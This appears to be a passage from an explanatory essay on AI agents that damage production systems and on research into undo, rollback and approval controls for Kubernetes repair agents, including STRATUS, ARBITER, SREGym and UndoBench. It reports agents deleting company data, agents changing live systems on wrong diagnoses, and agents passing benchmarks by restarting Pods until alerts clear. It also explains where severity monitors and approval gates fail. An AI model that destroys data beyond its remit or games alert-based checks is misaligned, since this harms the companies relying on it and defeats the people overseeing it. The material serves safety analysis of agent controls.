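Nobody appears to have published how many of the things agents delete are later recovered. The largest collection of cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from Cyera, which sells data security. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They classify 65 incidents as deletions and another 23 as silent failures, in which nobody sees the damage at first.

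Halamish and Tokarev give no recoverability figures. Their three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188 or 344, and they don't explain the difference. They believe companies hide many cases, while dramatic deletions attract press coverage, so the proportions are also unreliable.

They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Crane and Railway had announced its recovery a month earlier. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, also called the deletion "an irreversible action" in comments to ITPro. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the deletion was probably R3, because Railway's staff could restore the volume but Crane could not. But Crane didn't know about Railway's disaster backups beforehand, so he would have had to treat the deletion as R4. A more useful count would record, for each deletion, whether the data came back, which copy it came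 from and who had to retrieve it.

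## Agents that undo their own changes

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data from copies that their hosting companies held. Several research systems instead make recovery part of the agent's work, using software that records a system's state before each change and reverses the change if matters get worse.

STRATUS, the most fully developed system of this kind, repairs failures in applications running on Kubernetes without human help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that an agent sent to fix an outage will make it worse, which they see as a main barrier to letting agents run live systems.

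### Checkpoint, execute, then commit or abort

STRATUS divides the work among four agents, and a fixed program decides which one runs next. The detection agent detects failures, and the diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both can only read from the system. The mitigation agent plans a repair, splits it into commands and runs them. If the repair fails, the undo agent reverses the commands.

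To decide whether a repair has failed, Chen and colleagues define a severity for every state of the system:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers that express how much each kind of trouble matters. A complete outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in transactions, a term from databases for a group of steps that takes effect as a whole or not at all:

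1. Checkpoint: STRATUS records the state before the first command.
2. Execute: the mitigation agent runs its commands in order.
3. Commit or abort: if the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee Transactional No-Regression.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty image. The agent reduces a service to zero copies, switches it to the new image and returns it to three copies. Severity starts at 15 and rises to 24, then 30. Since 30 is higher than 15, STRATUS aborts, and severity returns to 15. The paper gives only the totals, so the counts below are invented to fit them, with weights of 1, 5 and 10.

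| Moment | Alerts | Violations | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 5 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Partway through | 9 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| After the last command | 10 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| After the undo | 5 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

With a good image, the same three commands raise severity from 15 to 22 and then lower it to 11, and STRATUS commits. Many sound repairs temporarily increase severity, so the rule compares only the starting and final values.

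### The stack of recorded changes

STRATUS doesn't copy the whole system at a checkpoint. For each command that changes something, it puts an entry on a stack with the command, the type of object and the object's earlier state. In the failed-image example, the stack would hold three entries:

| Order | Command | State saved before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce to zero copies | Old image, three copies |
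| 2 | Switch the image | Old image, no copies |
| 3 | Return to three copies | Faulty image, no copies |

The undo agent works through the entries from last to first, which leaves three copies of the old image running. The stack covers every kind of Kubernetes object the agent changed, whereas `kubectl rollout undo` restores only a Deployment's Pod template. If the shop's agent had worked this way, the undo should have restored both the old checkout image and the payment timeout in the ConfigMap.

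The stack is useful only if every entry can be reversed, so STRATUS rejects or replaces commands that can't be. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks namespace deletion, interactive sessions, and several commands joined in one line, which are hard to check.

Chen and colleagues include an abridged record of one run. A hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the objects that tell Kubernetes what kind of disk to create, so its databases couldn't start. The mitigation agent first created a storage class for a kind of disk the test cluster couldn't supply. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change that setting later, so the wrong storage class would have blocked the right one. The undo agent deleted the wrong one, and the mitigation agent created correct ones on its second attempt.

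In that run, STRATUS reversed an attempt that had failed to fix the fault but hadn't obviously made anything worse. This is stricter than the commit rule. The run also shows that the undo agent is a language model instructed to call a rollback tool until the stack is empty. Chen and colleagues describe its work as mechanical, and an ordinary program loop would do it without any chance of stopping early.

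### Three assumptions and a short proof

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo restores the checkpointed state exactly.
- **Bounded risk.** A transaction contains at most a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

The 20-step limit came from tests of limits from 3 to 30 steps. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the success rate rose from 0% at three steps to about 54% at ten, and the tested agents stopped improving after about 15. The limit therefore reflects how many steps a repair needs, but it doesn't cap how long a transaction lasts, because one command can take a second or several minutes.

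The proof is by induction on the claim that severity outside a transaction never exceeds *b*, its value when the detection agent first notices the failure. At the start, severity equals *b*. There are only three ways to reach the next moment outside a transaction. If an agent has only read from the system, nothing has changed. If a transaction has committed, the rule required severity to be no higher than before the transaction. If a transaction has aborted, the faithful undo has restored the earlier state. In each case, severity is still at most *b*.

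This guarantees that the agents don't leave things worse, but not that they improve them. Chen and colleagues write that severity keeps falling, but their rule also accepts a change that leaves severity unchanged.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of staged failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also ran it with a single attempt, and with retries but no undo, so that each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left. The table shows the number of problems solved with GPT-4o.

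| | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved more problems by retrying when it could undo its changes. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, with a limit of nine retries. It solved nine of the 13 problems, a small sample, using the best of five settings for how much the model's output varies. The other four settings solved between 33% and 56% of the same problems, still above the 23% for retries without undo. Undo didn't make up for a weak model, as STRATUS solved only three of the 13 with GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3.

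On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight problems, restarting the failing Pods was enough, because the fault-injection tool didn't recognise the new Pods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real misconfiguration. They add that the agent could often correct its own mistakes, such as a nonexistent image name, on the next attempt. Undo seems to matter most when a failed attempt leaves behind something that blocks the next one, such as the wrong storage class.

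Retries slowed STRATUS, which averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while the best of the other agents solved six problems and averaged under four minutes.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof depends most on the assumption of faithful undo, which is also the hardest to satisfy. Chen and colleagues say that their implementation enforces it, but they concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice when an application keeps its own state or deals with outside systems, and that some operations need compensation instead. They argue that Kubernetes and similar platforms already move objects towards a declared state, so a recorded state is easy to reapply. That argument holds for a Deployment, but reapplying a recorded state does not unsend an email or reverse a payment. The undo also sends commands to the cluster it is repairing, and those commands may fail if the agent has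 broken the cluster's control system. The proof does not cover this case.

The severity measure counts alerts, violations and unhealthy machines, so it can't detect lost data or wrong answers. Suppose an agent clears a "disk full" alert by deleting old orders. Severity falls when the alert clears, so under the rule the agent commits the change. Only the ban on commands without an undo could prevent this, and Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every destructive action. A checkout that miscalculates discounts would pass too, as it did in the canary example. Before declaring a repair finished, Chen and colleagues check that the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and the components are healthy, but none of these checks compares the answers with the correct ones.

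The worsening inside a transaction, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", is hidden only from the other agents. Customers are using the service while severity rises from 15 to 30. Suppose the shop takes 200 orders an hour and each failed attempt stops checkout for five minutes. One failure would lose about 17 orders and nine would lose 150, yet the guarantee would hold throughout. If checkout was already down, the attempts would lose no additional orders, but if only 30% of payments were failing, the attempts would do more harm than waiting.

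The single-writer rule covers only STRATUS's own agents. In a real company, autoscalers, GitOps tools and engineers also change the same objects. If a colleague edits a Deployment during a transaction, an undo that restores the saved object would erase the edit, much as Waghmare and Sufi found with text files. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous writers as a limitation. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading. In production, traffic can rise or another machine can fail during that time, so severity can exceed *b* without the agent causing it.

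A broader argument for undo is that it lets a team check small steps instead of having to trust a whole plan. Without it, an agent can also damage the system with nothing to limit the harm. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not guarantee safety in general.

### A test cluster that reverts by itself

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes an open-source framework in which a separate controller, rather than the agent, undoes changes. The framework injects a fault into a Kubernetes cluster and lets an agent respond. Before the agent changes anything important, the controller saves the current state. After the change, it monitors the service for a few seconds and reverts the change if performance drops. The agent gets a short mechanical reason for the revert and can use it in its next attempt.

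The controller covers changes to one Deployment, ConfigMap or Secret at a time. Helm operations, which change many objects at once, go to an approver. In the tests, the approver is a program that imitates a person and can refuse. After two reverts in the same incident, the third attempt pauses for human review. STRATUS allows nine retries and used five or more in over 30% of its AIOpsLab problems, so the two-revert limit would have stopped some runs that might have succeeded, but it would also have kept the later attempts from affecting customers.

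The published experiment tests whether agents do better when they can look up reports of past incidents, not whether the reverts help. The average gain was about four points on a 100-point scale and was not statistically significant. The method is still relevant to STRATUS, because Odmark and colleagues found that their early, small samples had overstated effects roughly threefold. A few seconds of watching would miss a fault that appears later, such as the shop's failed payments.

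### ARBITER and its missing monitors

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives the agent much less freedom. A planner, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, proposes one action from a list of four. An ordinary program checks the proposal against limits and policies, and only that program can change the cluster. Habibi and Leon-Garcia describe restoring the earlier state if an action goes wrong, but have implemented this for only two of the four actions.

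| Action | Limit | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | One copy | ARBITER restores the old number if Pods stop being ready |
| Change a service's CPU allowance | 0.1 of a processor core | ARBITER restores the old allowance on the same condition |
| Evict a Pod so that it moves elsewhere | One Pod | No monitor |
| Return to an earlier image | No added capacity | No monitor |

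ARBITER records success as soon as it has evicted a Pod or returned to an earlier image. Evicting one Pod usually does little harm. Returning to an earlier image is riskier because the old image may no longer fit the current settings or database, as the shop's engineer discovered. The two existing monitors check only whether Pods are ready.

The main result also comes from image rollback. Habibi and Leon-Garcia released a faulty image in ten test runs. It used too much CPU in five and was merely slow in the other five. ARBITER, using fixed rules, restored the right image in all ten, in about 80 seconds on average. Kubernetes' own autoscaler added copies of the faulty image in the high-CPU runs and did nothing in the slow ones. ARBITER takes the target image from its record of the recent change instead of assuming that the previous revision is good.

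Habibi and Leon-Garcia then gave ten recorded cases to three of Anthropic's Claude models, and each model chose the same rollback in every case. The program accepted 77 of 78 model outputs and refused one that asked for three extra copies instead of one. It also refused all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a request to delete a namespace. In a live test on a social-network application, the delay showed up at the entry point but came from a service further back, and Claude Sonnet chose the right service in all five runs. However, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.4 seconds in the median run with Claude, compared with 3.1 seconds with the autoscaler, which never touched the faulty service. Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim only that the model picked the right target.

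Every action in these tests needed approval, but the test program automatically approved any plan that passed the checks. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the limits, but they didn't test whether a person would have caught a bad plan.

### How current agents repair faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with STRATUS, provides the largest comparison. The researchers built 90 failures in live Kubernetes systems and ran each agent three times on every one, first without unrelated disturbances and then with them. The disturbances were random, such as a Pod crashing and recovering. Two occurred every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired the failure and the share in which it correctly identified the cause.

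| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, disturbed | Cause found, quiet | Cause found, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 40.4% | 38.1% |

STRATUS with Claude Sonnet had the best repair rate in the quiet system, and Clark and colleagues credit its undo-and-retry mechanism. But it led Claude Code, a general coding agent that uses the same model, by only three points, and the two agents differ in more than undo. With disturbances, STRATUS fell 15 points behind. This may be because STRATUS decides whether to undo a repair by checking the system's health. An unrelated crash during that check could make a good repair look like a failure, and STRATUS would then reverse it.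 Clark and colleagues don't test this explanation.

On 13 problems of a new kind, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, STRATUS repaired 59% without disturbances and 31% with them. Claude Code repaired about three-quarters in both conditions. In the disk-error case, both agents attributed the fault to the application in every run.

Agents often repaired a fault without understanding it. In the quiet system, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet repaired 89% of failures when it identified the cause correctly, averaging 1.9 attempts, and 62% when it got the cause wrong, averaging 3.8. Some agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, and others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Trial and error often works, but it means that these agents change live systems based on wrong diagnoses, and each of those changes has to be undone.

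Clark and colleagues report that an agent can "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting Pods until the alert clears. Their benchmark, SREGym, checks the state of the system itself, so an agent can't pass just by clearing the alert.

### When the agent doesn't know whether its change happened

An undo stack works only if the agent knows which of its commands took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in cases where this is unclear. For example, an agent sends a request to renew a subscription, the server charges the card, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees a timeout, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice.

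The study ran every task twice from the same random starting point, once normally and once with the lost reply, to separate agents that can't do the task from agents that can do it but can't recover. Its main experiment covered 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 tasks, with two small Llama models. The agents completed the task normally in 83.5% of the pairs. They also succeeded after the lost reply in only 46.7% of those pairs.

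| Method after the lost reply | Recovered, among pairs where the agent could do the task | Trials with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Try again with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Try again using the agent's own journal | 43.9% | 51.7% |

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks whose servers supported keys, recovery was complete and there were no duplicates. Most of the other servers ignored the key, and in five tasks every retry duplicated the effect. The overall gain from keys was therefore not statistically significant.

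The journal is the closest of the three to STRATUS's stack, and it barely helped. It recorded what the agent had sent, but in this test the agent couldn't check what had happened on the server. Sah and colleagues, who also developed the journal method, note that the test withheld the remote checks and reversal commands the method would normally use. They report the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

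This matters less for Kubernetes, because an agent can read an object to see whether it changed, and restoring the same saved state twice does no harm. Repeating a compensating action such as a refund isn't safe in the same way. If the reply gets lost and the agent sends the refund again, the customer gets the money twice. Sah and colleagues include faults during compensation in their classification, but their experiments cover only faults around the original change.

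### Should agents act, or only propose?

Chen and colleagues want agents to act because people can't keep up with failures at the scale of modern clouds. Their own results contain the best evidence for this view. The first plan worked on only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. The other seven successes came from trying, undoing and trying again, and asking for approval each time would have delayed every round. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested that approval is also a weak filter when people get many requests. Newer models need fewer attempts, but in SREGym even the best agent named the wrong cause in more than a quarter of its quiet runs. A reviewer who trusted its explanation would often have approved a plan for the wrong fault.

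The argument for letting agents only propose changes is that an undo protects only against failures it can detect and reverse, and the worst losses in practice were not of that kind. A severity score wouldn't have reflected most of what the DataTalks.Club agent destroyed until it was gone, and re-creating an empty database could have cleared the alerts. Because Grigorev now runs Terraform himself, someone who knows which database matters has to act before a plan can delete anything. Habibi and Leon-Garcia defend a milder version, in which the model may choose an action but never has the authority to carry it out. Their results show that a short list of permitted actions stops absurd requests with little overhead. Cai and colleagues likewise found that such a list accounted for more than half of GuardedAct's reduction in damage.

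Neither side has shown that its arrangement is better in production. No one approved or rejected the agents' plans in these tests, so the tests don't measure how many bad plans a reviewer would stop or how long an outage would last while an agent waits for approval. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test clusters.

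The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse. Of the six changes the shop's agent made, an agent like STRATUS could have made two, the new checkout version and the timeout, since both are Kubernetes objects with a saved earlier state. The load balancer, the firewall rule and the encryption key belong to the cloud provider, and the dropped column belongs to the database. An agent like STRATUS would have had to propose those four changes to someone else.

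For the two Kubernetes changes, it seems better to let the agent act during an outage, provided that a separate program holds the stack and triggers the undo, and that a person takes over after two or three failures. The case is weaker outside an outage. The shop's checkout was only slow, so waiting ten minutes for a reviewer would have done little harm, while a failed experiment would have blocked paying customers. A team can let the agent do more by first rehearsing each undo on a staging copy, as DynamoDB's engineers do with their rollbacks, and still requiring a reviewer for any action whose undo fails.
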